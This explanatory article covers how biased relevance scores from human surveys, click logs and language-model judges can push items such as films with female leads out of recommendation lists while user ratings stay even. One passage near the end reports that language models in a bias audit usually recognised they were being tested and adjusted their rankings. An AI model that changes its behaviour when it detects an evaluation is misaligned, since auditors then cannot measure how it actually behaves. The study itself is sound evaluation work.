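# How biased relevance scores change what a recommender selects while user ratings stay even

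## Relevance scores, user ratings and the top of the list

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a catalogue too large to look through, such as the films on a streaming service, the posts in a social feed or the products in an online shop. Most recommenders give each item a relevance score, a number for how well it fits a user, search query, genre or tag, and show the items with the highest scores. The scores are based on people's judgements, records of clicks or the output of models. If they are too low for items linked to one social group, such as films with a woman in the lead role, those items drop off the list. This can happen even when the people who find those items anyway enjoy them as much as the rest, so user ratings look even although the list is skewed.

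### Collecting, scoring, selecting

A recommender collects candidates, scores them, and shows the best k, where k is the number of places in the list. It collects candidates first because scoring every item carefully would be slow. In a large online shop, according to *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024), a light, fast model narrows a catalogue of perhaps millions of products to some hundreds. A more detailed model then ranks those, and the customer sees the top k.

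The social network X (2026) has published the code of its "For You" feed, which follows the same plan. The system gathers recent posts from accounts that the user follows, adds posts from strangers that a similarity search has turned up, and throws out duplicates, old posts and posts with words the user has muted. A neural network adapted from the language model Grok then predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions, among them liking it, replying to it, clicking on it and blocking its author. The score is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

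score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. The system makes some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, then sorts the posts by score and keeps the top k.

The list is usually a tiny fraction of the catalogue. Netflix offered about 7,000 titles in the United States in October 2025, and Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, report that most users engage with the recommendations in a block of 25 titles, or about one in 280, at the top left of the home page. To find a title outside the block, users have to scroll further or search for it by name.

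Many companies divide the scoring again, into a rough ranking and a fine one. An item has to survive every stage, so a score that is too low at any stage removes it. Newer designs merge the stages. *OneTrans-V2* (ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, 2026) describes a single model that handles everything from retrieval to final ranking, with the rough ranking learning from the fine one. The company reports large gains in sales and speed. A likely side effect is that the rough ranking will tend to repeat the fine ranking's errors about a set of items.

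### A score before, a rating after

The relevance score is easy to confuse with the user rating, which is the mark a user gives an item after trying it. The tag genome is a data set that records how strongly each of about a thousand tags applies to films on the recommendation site MovieLens. *The Tag Genome Dataset for Books* (2022) gives the example of *The Godfather*, which has a score of 0.93 out of 1 for the tag "gangster". This score describes what kind of film it is. A system filling a row of gangster films could use the score to put *The Godfather* near the front before any user of the service had watched it.

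Unlike a relevance score, a star rating records how much a user enjoyed watching a film. GroupLens (2021), the research group behind MovieLens, defines it this way in its data documentation, on a scale from half a star to five stars. Somebody who was bored by *The Godfather* might give it two stars and still agree that it is a gangster film. Nobody could tell from *Toy Story*'s average of 3.89 stars on MovieLens that it is a cartoon.

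The ratings and relevance scores also come from different groups of people, one much larger than the other. The GroupLens files hold about 28.5 million ratings by some 247,000 users, who rated films they had picked themselves. For the relevance scores, the researchers surveyed users about how strongly given tags applied to given films, and 679 users supplied 58,903 answers. An algorithm learned from these answers, together with reviews, tags and ratings, and then produced more than ten million scores, one for every pairing of 9,734 films with 1,084 tags, so a film can have a full set of scores without any person having given them.

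Tag scores are not fully separate from user ratings, because a film's average rating is one of the inputs to the algorithm that predicts them. How much viewers enjoyed a film can therefore affect a score that is supposed to describe its content. But the average rating is only one of several inputs, and a film can score very low for "war" or "action" and still have excellent ratings.

### What the scores stand in for

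Ideally, a recommender would select items based on whether the person would be glad to have seen them. Nobody can measure that beforehand, so the system uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) point out in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* that relevance has no single agreed meaning. Some systems treat it as a match of topic and others as usefulness to the person searching, and the two can differ.

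The commonest source for the proxy is clicks. Since people cannot click on what they have not looked at, engineers correct for the item's place in the list with a browsing model, which in its simplest form assumes that a user clicks on an item if and only if he or she has looked at it and finds it relevant:

P(click) = P(looked at) × P(relevant)

Suppose 3 in 100 users click on an item, and engineers assume that 30 in 100 look at its position in the list. The inferred relevance is 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.1. If they had assumed that 60 in 100 look at that position, the same clicks would have given 0.05. The result therefore depends on an assumption about attention as well as on users' behaviour. Items that never reach a visible position have no clicks to correct.

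The alternative is to pay people to judge relevance. Balagopalan and colleagues note that outside annotators struggle to judge what someone else would find relevant, and that the work costs too much to cover a large catalogue. Companies therefore use these judgements mostly to evaluate systems and seldom to train them.

Errors in a proxy can be harmless when they vary from item to item, but they cause problems when they run in the same direction for a whole item group, meaning items that share a social attribute. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2023) model this case in *Maximizing Submodular Functions for Recommendation in the Presence of Biases*. Submodular functions are rules for valuing a list in which each further item of the same kind adds less. The paper's examples of item groups are films with a male protagonist versus all other films, and tweets in Standard English versus tweets in African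 American English. The latent utility of an item or list is its true value to users, which the platform does not see. The observed utility is the value that the platform calculates from its scores. In the model, an item's observed utility rises with its latent utility, but by a rule that can differ between groups. The simplest rule multiplies all the true values in a group by a constant bias factor below 1. A better film therefore still scores higher than a worse one from the same group, and the bias distorts only comparisons across groups.

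Suppose three films compete for two places on a list. Their latent utilities for a viewer are 0.9 for film A, 0.8 for film B and 0.7 for film C. The system's observed utilities are correct for A and C, but B belongs to a group whose scores are too low, and its observed utility is 0.6. The system therefore shows A and C, which have a total latent utility of 1.6. A and B would have given the viewer 1.7, so the viewer loses about 6%, while the maker of B loses the place entirely.

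Places in the list also differ in value. Exposure is the share of users' attention that an item or group receives from its places in the list. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) explains that it depends on how often the system recommends the item and at which rank. Attention falls quickly towards the bottom, partly because many people read from the top and stop at the first acceptable item, a habit that *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) discusses as position bias. Researchers usually give each rank a weight, and a common choice is 1/log₂(rank + 1). In a list of five, the weights are 1, 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 and 0.39, so the top place receives 34% of the attention and the fifth 13%. A group whose only item is fourth has 20% of the places and about 15% of the exposure.

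Some inequality of this kind is unavoidable. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) observe in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* that even a system with a perfect model of relevance must place one of two equally good items above the other. These differences can average out over many lists, but a score that is too low for a whole group puts that group at a disadvantage every time.

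### Equal enjoyment, unequal selection

Two groups of films can please their audiences equally and still have very unequal chances of reaching the list. Mehrotra and Vishnoi found that in some MovieLens genres, films with male leads had around three times the relevance scores of other films, while ratings differed by a few per cent. They used ratings as a stand-in for latent utility. This is reasonable, since ratings at least record what people thought of the film, but ratings, like relevance scores, are still a proxy.

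Unequal exposure alone does not prove that anything has gone wrong. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* notes that a recommender that pushed niche films on the general public would spread exposure more evenly but leave many viewers dissatisfied. This section is about items that would have served users as well as the ones recommended in their place, but whose relevance scores did not reflect this.

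The most visible harm falls on makers. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, which totalled 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million users and estimated that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it. They also estimated that much more of a recommended title's advantage comes from reaching people it suits than from the recommendation itself, and a faulty score undermines that matching. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) stresses that many businesses and individuals depend on such platforms for their income. It cites simulations in which unfair treatment leads makers, especially those of niche work,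 to change what they make to suit the recommender. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) describes how the damage can build up, because recommenders often give most exposure to those who are already ahead, leaving newcomers few chances to grow. The amount of money at stake is harder to estimate. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) warns that exposure is only a proxy for income, and that two makers with equal exposure may earn quite different amounts.

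Users lose too, though they are unlikely to know it. The best evidence that poor matching harms them comes from an experiment that Aridor and colleagues, all Netflix employees at the time, ran on more than 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender, and the other received every improvement as Netflix released it. People with the improved version watched more, and their viewing shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. The researchers' explanation is that a recommender with too little information about a title recommends hits instead, and some people who would have liked that title then watch nothing. The experiment tested the effects of popularity, not social group, but a score that is too low for any other reason would hide a good match in the same way.

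The average user probably loses little. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that even completely random recommendations would reduce engagement on Netflix by only 16%, since people would search for themselves or settle for something else. Viewers who miss one good film can watch another, so a platform that tracks only total engagement may see little sign of a problem. The problem is still serious for the film's makers, who have no substitute for the viewers they lose.

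Average ratings are no better at revealing the bias. Only people who found an item and tried it can rate it, so people the list never led to a film have no effect on its average. If 50 people have seen one war film and 5,000 have seen another, and both audiences give 3.5 stars on average, comparing the averages shows no difference between the films.

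## How stereotypes enter scores made from human judgements

A stereotype can enter a relevance score through the people who judge the items, or through the data an algorithm uses to predict their judgements. Companies rarely publish the judgements or the data. The tag genome is an exception, since GroupLens' *MovieLens Tag Genome Dataset 2021* (2021) includes the survey answers and everything else needed to recompute its film scores.

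### The survey behind the scores

GroupLens researchers built the scores to select films for Movie Tuner, a MovieLens feature that let people ask for a film like *Pulp Fiction* but with more action. Vig (2010), one of its designers, explains in *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces* that the system needed an ordering of the films for every tag to answer such requests.

The researchers asked users how strongly certain tags applied to films they had already watched. Users answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"), or said they were not sure. The published file holds 58,903 answers about 5,546 films. Kotkov, Maslov and Neovius (2021) analysed these answers in *Revisiting the Tag Relevance Prediction Problem*. Without the "not sure" answers, 51,163 remained, covering 40,013 film-tag pairs. Only 5,942 of these pairs had more than one answer, so for about 85% of them the human judgement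 is one person's opinion.

People who judged the same pair often disagreed, and the standard deviation of their answers averaged 0.74 points. The average was 0.87 for matters of opinion such as "good acting" and 0.71 for factual tags, which Kotkov and colleagues took to include genres. They suggest that people may have forgotten scenes, misunderstood tags or used the scale differently. Stereotypes could also cause disagreement if only some people hold them. But a stereotype that everybody shares would lower all the answers without causing disagreement. Collecting more answers per pair would reduce the effect of individual quirks but not this shared error.

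The file lists only the user, film, tag and answer, so it cannot show whether men and women answered differently.

### The eight inputs

An algorithm then learned to predict the answers from eight inputs for each film-tag pair. The lead's gender is not one of them, so a gap in scores between films about women and films about men would have to come from what users write, tag and rate. Neither Vig nor Kotkov and colleagues tested for such a gap, and the ways a stereotype could enter the scores are inferences from how the inputs work.

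Two of the inputs measure how often the tag appears in the film's reviews on the website IMDb, once as written and once with words cut to their stems, so that "wars" counts as "war". A film scores lower on these inputs if reviewers describe it in other terms. For example, reviewers may write mostly about friendship and grief when the film is about army nurses, but use the word "war" repeatedly when it is about a platoon of men. Kotkov and colleagues define these inputs as counts, so a film with few reviews is also likely to have fewer mentions. GroupLens' *Tag Genome Data Set README*, written for the original release, says that scores may be slightly less accurate for very obscure films. If films about women have fewer reviews on average, part of any gap in their scores could come from popularity.

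The third input is 1 if any MovieLens user has applied the tag to the film and 0 if nobody has. A zero can mean that the tag does not fit or that nobody thought to add it. For example, users might tag a film about female soldiers for its women and leave out "war", which they would have added to a film about male soldiers.

Two more inputs measure the similarity between a tag and a film by latent semantic indexing, which treats words as related if they often occur in the same texts. The first uses the film's other tags, and the second uses the words in its reviews. A film can be rated similar to "war" even if no reviewer uses the word, as long as reviewers write about soldiers and battles. But if most war films are about men, words such as "he" and "brothers" may also end up close to "war", and "she" and "mother" further away. A film about women would then be rated less similar to "war" because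 its reviews contain words like "she" and "mother".

Research on newer technology makes this more plausible. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, gave five neural search models pairs of texts that were identical except for gendered words. Gender should have been irrelevant to the queries, yet changing those words changed the relevance scores. They traced the effect to the embeddings, the numbers a model uses to represent each word. The parts of the model that passed the effect on also carried information about which words the query and text shared, so it may be hard to remove the gender effect without damaging word matching. Latent semantic indexing is much older and simpler than these models, and nobody has run the same test on the tag genome.

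The sixth input is high if users rate the film in much the same way as they rate films that carry the tag. An earlier MovieLens feature that Vig describes relied on this reasoning alone: if people who like action films rate *Die Hard* highly, then "action" must be highly relevant to *Die Hard*. This reasoning can fail if a film attracts an unusual audience. A war film with a female lead might appeal to many people who seldom watch war films. Its rating pattern would then differ from that of other war films, even if it contained many battles.

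The seventh input, the film's average rating, is the least likely source of a large gap, because average ratings on MovieLens differ by only a few per cent between films with male leads and other films.

The last input is a prediction from a separate regression, which uses the other inputs and the number of times users have applied the tag to estimate whether the film has the tag. Any distortion in the other inputs can therefore enter the final score twice, directly and through this estimate.

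### Regression and neural network

Vig and colleagues tried four kinds of regression. The best one, which missed the survey answers by 0.85 points on average, became the original tag genome algorithm. Kotkov and colleagues later introduced TagDL, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. It uses the same eight inputs as the regression, plus the identity of the tag. In their tests, TagDL had an average error of 0.811 points, compared with 0.833 for the regression and 1.451 for always guessing the average answer.

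An improvement of 2.6% in accuracy does not measure fairness, because both algorithms learn from the same survey answers that the researchers used to measure error. If people rated films about women half a point too low for "war" (0.125 on the final scale of 0 to 1), an algorithm that reproduced this mistake would count as more accurate than one that avoided it. The same problem could affect books, since GroupLens' *Book Genome Dataset* contains tag scores from the same two algorithms.

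The choice of algorithm makes a difference to very low scores, which are common. In the 2021 files from GroupLens, one film scores 0.042 for the tag "airplane" with the regression and 0.007 with TagDL. Both scores mean the film has almost nothing to do with airplanes, but the first is six times the second. Researchers who compare groups by the ratio of their average scores, as some have done genre by genre, should therefore check that the ratio holds for both algorithms.

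### Experiments on gender and relevance

To find out whether people judge relevance by group, researchers need to change the group a text mentions and keep everything else the same. Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) created *Grep-BiasIR*, the data set that Chen and colleagues later used, for this purpose. It has 118 gender-neutral search queries, each with one text that answers the query and one that does not. Every text has a female, a male and a neutral version, for a total of 708. For the query "how to become ceo", the three versions of one text are about what enables some "women", "men" or "people" to become CEOs. Two researchers checked the material and noted which gender people would stereotypically expect for each query. The team acknowledges that the person who wrote the queries and both checkers were women with a Western background, which may have influenced their choices.

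Most of the same team then ran a user study, which Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* They took six queries and recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Fifty people judged each text on a scale from 0 (non-relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). These are the average scores for the texts that answered the query:

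| Query | Expected stereotype | Female version | Male version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how to easily clean at home | female | 2.10 | 1.76 | 0.053 |
| when do babies start eating whole food | female | 1.74 | 1.64 | 0.740 |
| what is considered plus size | female | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.621 |
| what is the IQ of a gifted person | male | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.346 |
| how to become ceo | male | 1.62 | 1.74 | 0.690 |
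| how to build muscles | male | 1.38 | 1.48 | 0.628 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if gender had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Five of the six differences go in the direction of the stereotype, but none meets that standard. Five or more out of six would go in that direction by chance about 11% of the time.

The largest difference, for cleaning, is 0.34 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Even this may have little to do with stereotypes, because the female version of the text mentioned a "housewife" and the male version a "houseman", a word so unusual that it could have put people off by itself.

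The results for the irrelevant texts are no clearer. The male version scored higher for all six queries, whatever the stereotype. The only significant difference in the main study (p = 0.048) was contrary to expectation. For the query about plus sizes, people found a text on underweight men more relevant than the same text on underweight women. With twelve comparisons, one such result by chance is unsurprising. In a smaller follow-up with ten women and ten men per task, the judges' gender made no significant difference, but only a very large effect would have been detectable in a sample that small.

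The study is weak evidence that stereotypes have an influence, but it does not rule one out. With 50 people per version, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a point, and smaller ones could still matter. The paper's introduction says female stereotypes apparently have a significant influence, but the team admits in the discussion that it cannot draw reliable conclusions. Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) repeat the introduction's claim in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*.

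An older experiment with pictures gives better evidence. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, collected Google's image results for 45 occupations and rearranged them into sets of eight with different proportions of women and men, including some with only one gender. Participants, again American workers on Mechanical Turk, saw one set per occupation. They chose the image they would use to illustrate the job in a business presentation, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the whole set matched the search.

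People tended to choose images that matched the job's usual gender (p = 0.025). In the researchers' statistical model, a participant had about a 7% chance of choosing a given image of a man for an occupation in which 10% of workers are men, and about a 14% chance for one in which 90% are men. Choosing at random from eight images would give each image a 12.5% chance.

The quality ratings followed the same pattern (p = 0.0017). People rated sets with more men higher for male-dominated jobs and sets with more women higher for female-dominated jobs. For jobs with equal numbers of men and women, they showed no significant preference for all-male or all-female sets, which is evidence against a general preference for men. The participants' own gender made no significant difference.

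Images that go against a stereotype might be worse images. Kay and colleagues noticed, for example, that pictures of female construction workers were often sexualised caricatures. They therefore asked workers to rate the people in the images on eight qualities, such as "professional" and "competent", and adjusted the results for these ratings. The preference for stereotypical images remained. If stereotypes had also influenced the ratings of professionalism, the adjustment would have removed part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure, and the true preference would be larger than the adjusted results showed.

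The participants' estimates of the share of women in each occupation closely followed the official figures. But they seem to have treated the most typical image as the best match, which is reasonable when choosing one picture to represent a job. In a tag survey, the same habit would cause errors. Someone rating how strongly "war" applies to a film might give it a lower score because it differs from a typical war film, full of male soldiers, even if it contains just as much war.

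It is not known whether this happened on MovieLens. Its users had watched the films they judged, so they had far more information than a photograph or a few lines of text would provide, and stereotypes may have influenced them less.

Image results can also influence people's beliefs. Kay and colleagues asked participants to estimate the share of women in various jobs, waited two weeks, showed them manipulated image results and asked again. The images accounted for about 7% of the new estimates, which still depended mostly on what people had thought before. The researchers measured only the immediate effect. If it lasts, skewed lists could slightly reinforce the expectations people bring to their next judgements.

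### Clicks as relevance labels

Clicks, the most common source of relevance scores, can contain a similar error. People decide whether to click on a film before watching it, based on its title, a picture and perhaps a short description, so clicks are more like the choices in the image experiment than the answers in the MovieLens survey. If people pass over a film because its poster shows a woman, the log looks the same as it would if the subject had not interested them.

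The usual correction for an item's place in the list does not solve this. Suppose that people who look at items from a certain group click on them less often than their relevance warrants, by a bias factor β. The browsing model then becomes, in the form that Vardasbi and colleagues use:

P(click) = P(looked at) × β × P(relevant)

Suppose two films are each relevant to 10% of users, and 3,000 people look at each one. The first receives 300 clicks. The second belongs to a group with a β of 0.8, so it receives 240. Engineers who divide clicks by the number of people who looked will infer a relevance of 0.10 for the first film and 0.08 for the second. This correction fails because the 60 people for whom the second film was relevant but who did not click had also looked at it. A ranking model trained on these figures will score the second film as 20% less relevant.

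Some differences in clicks may reflect real preferences. A recommender that learns that a user prefers films about men is serving that user correctly. It makes an error if it lowers the scores of films the user skipped but would have enjoyed, or if it lowers a film's score for everyone because of what some users prefer.

### From a few judgements to the whole catalogue

One person misjudging one film does little damage, but a model can learn a rule from many such mistakes and apply it to films that nobody has judged. The tag genome has 10,551,656 scores but only 40,013 judged pairs, or more than 260 scores for each pair. At least 4,188 of its 9,734 films have no survey answers.

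The algorithm has no information about gender, so errors in people's answers can create a gap between groups only through an input that differs between them. Suppose people's answers for "war" are too low for films about women, and the reviews of those films also have low similarity to "war". The algorithm can then match the answers more closely by giving review similarity more weight, which lowers the "war" score of every film with reviews like these, including films that nobody judged. A gap can also arise when the answers are fair. If review similarity predicts the answers well for most films, the algorithm will rely on it, and films about women will score too low wherever their reviews use different words.

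In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) showed how a model picks up an irrelevant pattern. They took 1,000 pairs of a search query and a relevant document, and added about 200,000 unjudged documents. In one version of the experiment, they put a meaningless marker at the start of 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others, then trained two small neural search models on them. In the test, only half of the relevant documents had the marker, so it was useless as a clue. The models still had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked it. The marker did not affect a standard word-matching formula, which does not learn from judgements.

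The researchers found a similar effect in three leading search models that had learned from real judgements. In the training data, the documents marked as relevant tended to be comprehensive summaries of mainstream topics, while niche and technical documents often went unjudged. The models ranked mainstream summaries above other documents that were just as relevant. This preference persisted when the researchers compared Wikipedia paragraphs matched for other features that might have explained it. Its strength varied between collections, but the three models largely favoured the same documents, so replacing one with another would not have helped much. The study covers topic and style, not social groups. Still, a model could learn a preference for one group in the same way if that group's items were more likely to be labelled "relevant" in the training data.

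The scores can then become training data for other systems. *Multi-Task End-to-End Training Improves Conversational Recommendation* (2023) describes a model that recommends films in conversation. As part of its training, the model learned to name a film when given one to five tags for which the film had a tag genome score above 0.8. If a stereotype lowered a film's score for "war" from 0.81 to 0.79, the film could no longer serve as an example of a war film.

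## Relevance scores produced by language models

A large language model can score relevance without clicks or survey answers because it can follow a written description of what counts as relevant. It is also much cheaper than human annotators, and large companies now use language models to produce millions of relevance scores. These models learned from human writing and often from human judgements, so their scores can also reflect stereotypes.

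### From prompt to score

The prompt usually contains the query, a description of the item and a definition of each grade. In *Scaling Search Relevance*, Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to act as an evaluator for Apple's App Store. The prompt contains a search term, some facts about an app, descriptions of five relevance labels and a few apps that human judges have already labelled. The model must answer with only one label. UMBRELA, a toolkit that Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built to reproduce a method from Microsoft's Bing, uses grades from 0 to 3. A 0 means that a passage has nothing to do with the query, and a 1 means that it seems related but does not answer it.

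With only four or five grades, many items tie. A system that needs a finer ordering can use a probability instead. Language models write by giving every possible next word a number, called a logit, which is higher for likelier words. Engineers can ask whether an item is relevant and compare the logits of the two answers:

P(relevant) = e^(logit of "Yes") / (e^(logit of "Yes") + e^(logit of "No"))

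If the logits are 2.0 and 0.5, the probability is 0.82. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes another method, in which the model compares two passages at a time and each passage's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

The form of a model's output can affect how much bias is visible. *Prestige over merit* (2025) summarises an audit in which nine models rated machine-learning papers shown with different author details. The models favoured authors from highly ranked institutions, while gender effects were smaller and varied between models. Some biases that looked weak in the ratings reappeared in scores calculated from the models' word probabilities. A company that checks the ratings for bias but ranks by the probability-based scores could therefore miss bias in its rankings.

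### One judge for the whole catalogue

Running a large model on every search is slow, so companies often use it to label training data for a faster system. Apple fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on human judgements. On new examples it scored 0.80 on F1, a measure of labelling accuracy with a maximum of 1, while a general model ten times its size scored 0.38. Apple then added millions of the fine-tuned model's labels to the App Store ranker's training data. In a worldwide test, the share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24%, with the largest gains for rare searches. Those searches produce few clicks, so little other evidence is available to offset an error in the labels.

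*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge model with 8 billion parameters that grades jobs and member profiles from 0 to 4, tens of millions of times a day. LinkedIn uses the grades to train both the system that retrieves candidates and the smaller model that ranks the top 250, and to help decide which new versions to launch. The judge agrees well with human graders on average (a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it could still misgrade a particular group. If it graded one group's profiles too low, both retrieval and ranking would learn the error, and the evaluation would then count it as correct. The ranker also learns from clicks and messages, which might reduce the error or add to it.

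Human annotators share some stereotypes, but their other biases vary and partly cancel out, whereas a single model applies the same biases to every item. The best known is leniency. Balog and colleagues found that Gemini models graded more generously than human assessors, and *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of searches in Brazilian Portuguese, found the same tendency to be stronger in GPT-5 mini than in DeepSeek 3.2. Leniency matters when it varies with the kind of item or query. If it raises every score equally, it does no harm to a list because the order stays the same.

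In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) compared relevance judgements by Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with about 20,600 human judgements for 97 search queries. They grouped the query-document pairs into clusters of similar meaning and measured each model's agreement with the human assessors in each cluster. For some queries, agreement was high in one cluster and low in another.

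The researchers then examined the ten most unstable queries in each of two collections. Many were about definitions or policies, or had several possible meanings. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, the models rejected passages on coverage of breathing devices that the assessors had accepted. For "nonconformity in earth science", they used the social meaning of "nonconformity" and misjudged passages about geology. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 differed most from the assessors, while GPT-4o and Gemini were more consistent but tended to miss relevant passages.

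Some of this instability may be noise, because agreement in a small cluster can be high or low by chance. The study did not look at social groups, but the narrow reading of definitions could affect them. A model that takes "war film" to mean a film with battles might reject a film about army nurses that viewers would accept.

When language models both rank results and judge their relevance, the judge's labels can also inflate the ranker's score. Balog and colleagues reordered the results for two standard sets of search queries, using either language models or "oracles" that followed the human relevance labels, some with deliberate mistakes. They then scored the quality of each ordering from 0 to 1. For the 2019 queries, human labels gave the oracle without mistakes 0.892 and a ranker based on Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.747. With labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, that oracle scored 0.864 and the ranker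 0.947.

The oracle was bound to do well on the human labels, since it was built from them. The reversal is still large, and it also occurred with rankers based on the older T5 models, so it does not require a model to judge itself. Language models appear to assess relevance in similar ways that differ from those of the human assessors. A language-model judge may therefore give high scores to a ranker that makes the same mistakes. The experiments showed no sign of bias towards AI-written text, as scores from Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly changed when Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the documents.

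### Changing the name on an item

A recommender can be biased about items, for example by scoring a film too low because its lead is a woman, or about users, for example by giving a woman worse recommendations than a man with the same tastes. In *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found many studies of social bias about users but described such bias about items as "rarely studied explicitly". One reason is that researchers seldom know the gender or race of the people who made the items.

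The most detailed test of item identity concerns advertisers. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, studied two models. GPT-4o labelled how well an ad matched a search as good, fair or bad. A version of Qwen-7B, fine-tuned on 700,000 labelled examples, gave a probability of relevance. The team took 2,000 retail ads and 878 job ads from real logs, each paired with a search that named no company, and changed only the advertiser's name in the title, description and web address. GPT-4o labelled each version ten times, and Qwen-7B, whose output does not vary between runs, scored it once.

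| Advertiser in the ad | GPT-4o: bad (%) | GPT-4o: bad or fair (%) | Qwen-7B: mean probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: original | 11.7 | 51.0 | 64.3 |
| Retailer A | 14.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| Retailer B | 15.1 | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| Retailer C | 15.8 | 62.4 | 58.0 |
| Retailer D | 15.8 | 61.5 | 57.5 |
| Retailer E | 16.6 | 61.1 | 60.7 |
| Retailer F | 15.7 | 60.6 | 58.3 |
| Jobs: original | 9.9 | 56.3 | 64.5 |
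| Job Platform A | 14.4 | 59.6 | 65.8 |
| Job Platform B | 15.3 | 64.5 | 63.1 |

To protect company data, Microsoft shifted the published figures by undisclosed constants, so the differences between advertisers are meaningful but the levels are not.

Retailer A and Job Platform A both did well. This fits a bias towards famous names, since Retailer A is a large, widely recognised company and Job Platform A is better known than Job Platform B. But the pattern is uneven, and an advertiser's advantage depends partly on which model rates it. Retailer E received the most "bad" labels from GPT-4o but the highest scores from Qwen-7B.

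GPT-4o's preference for Retailer A over the average of the other five retailers was statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, the test compared repeated runs on the same 2,000 ads, so it shows that the difference is stable for those ads but not whether it would appear with others.

Every replacement retailer also did worse than the original advertiser, perhaps because ads fit the company that wrote them. For example, an ad for a black hat makes less sense under the name of a shop that sells no hats. Some of the differences between retailers could then reflect the models' information about what each one sells, which would be a fair reason for different scores. Readers cannot check this because the retailers' names are anonymized.

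Wang and colleagues also retrained Qwen-7B to test whether its training data had favoured Retailer A. In the original model, Retailer A scored 1.5 points above the average of the other five retailers. Removing a random half of Retailer A's training examples left a lead of 1.4 points. Removing half of its "good" and "fair" examples, while keeping the "bad" ones, eliminated the lead. This suggests that the labels attached to a name matter more than how often the name appears, although the evidence comes from one retailer and one model.

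Hiding company names from the model is a simpler remedy. This did not reduce Qwen-7B's accuracy when the search named no company, but it did when the user was looking for a particular company. The equivalent for a social group would be to hide the gender of a film's lead, but a film's description often reveals it in many places.

A larger experiment with newer models found little bias by race or gender. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cases were job applications, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients, with names that suggested a race and gender. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked cases in groups of four.

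None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Job applications with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than those with White names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092). With extra data, the difference in rank was 0.008 positions (interval −0.044 to +0.060), so any penalty for Black names in the hiring rankings was probably smaller than about a twentieth of a position. The limits on any such penalty were looser for credit and medical cases. The study used only twelve basic profiles in each field, and a name is a weaker cue than a whole film about women.

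Applications at the top of the prompt gained 0.11 positions, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference. If a recommender passes items to the model in the order of an earlier, biased ranking, the advantage of a top position could slightly reinforce that bias. Shuffling the items first, as *RecoAtlas* (2026) does when GPT-5.6 judges sets of products, spreads the advantage more evenly.

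Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models usually detected a bias test when the applications differed only in name. The models then ranked the applications equally, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. The main ranking test therefore varied the quality of the applications as well as the names, which made its purpose harder to detect.

### Language and the user's identity

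Wang and colleagues also translated 2,000 searches and their ads from English into Chinese and Finnish. GPT-4o labelled 7.1% of the Chinese pairs bad, compared with 8.0% of the English and 11.2% of the Finnish pairs. Qwen-7B showed nearly the opposite pattern, with average probabilities of 54.4% for Chinese, 66.7% for English and 71.3% for Finnish. Translation quality may explain part of these differences. Each search was in the same language as its ad, so the test does not show what happens when ads in different languages compete for the same search.

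The study kept the ad the same and varied the group named in the search, using phrases such as "Jobs for female" and "Jobs for male". Qwen-7B gave an engineering job a probability of 0.270 for "females" and 0.867 for "males", and a nursing job 0.871 for "females" and 0.246 for "males". GPT-4o's labels followed the same stereotypes. For race, GPT-4o rated an engineering job somewhat more relevant to "Black people" than to "White people", while Qwen-7B did the reverse.

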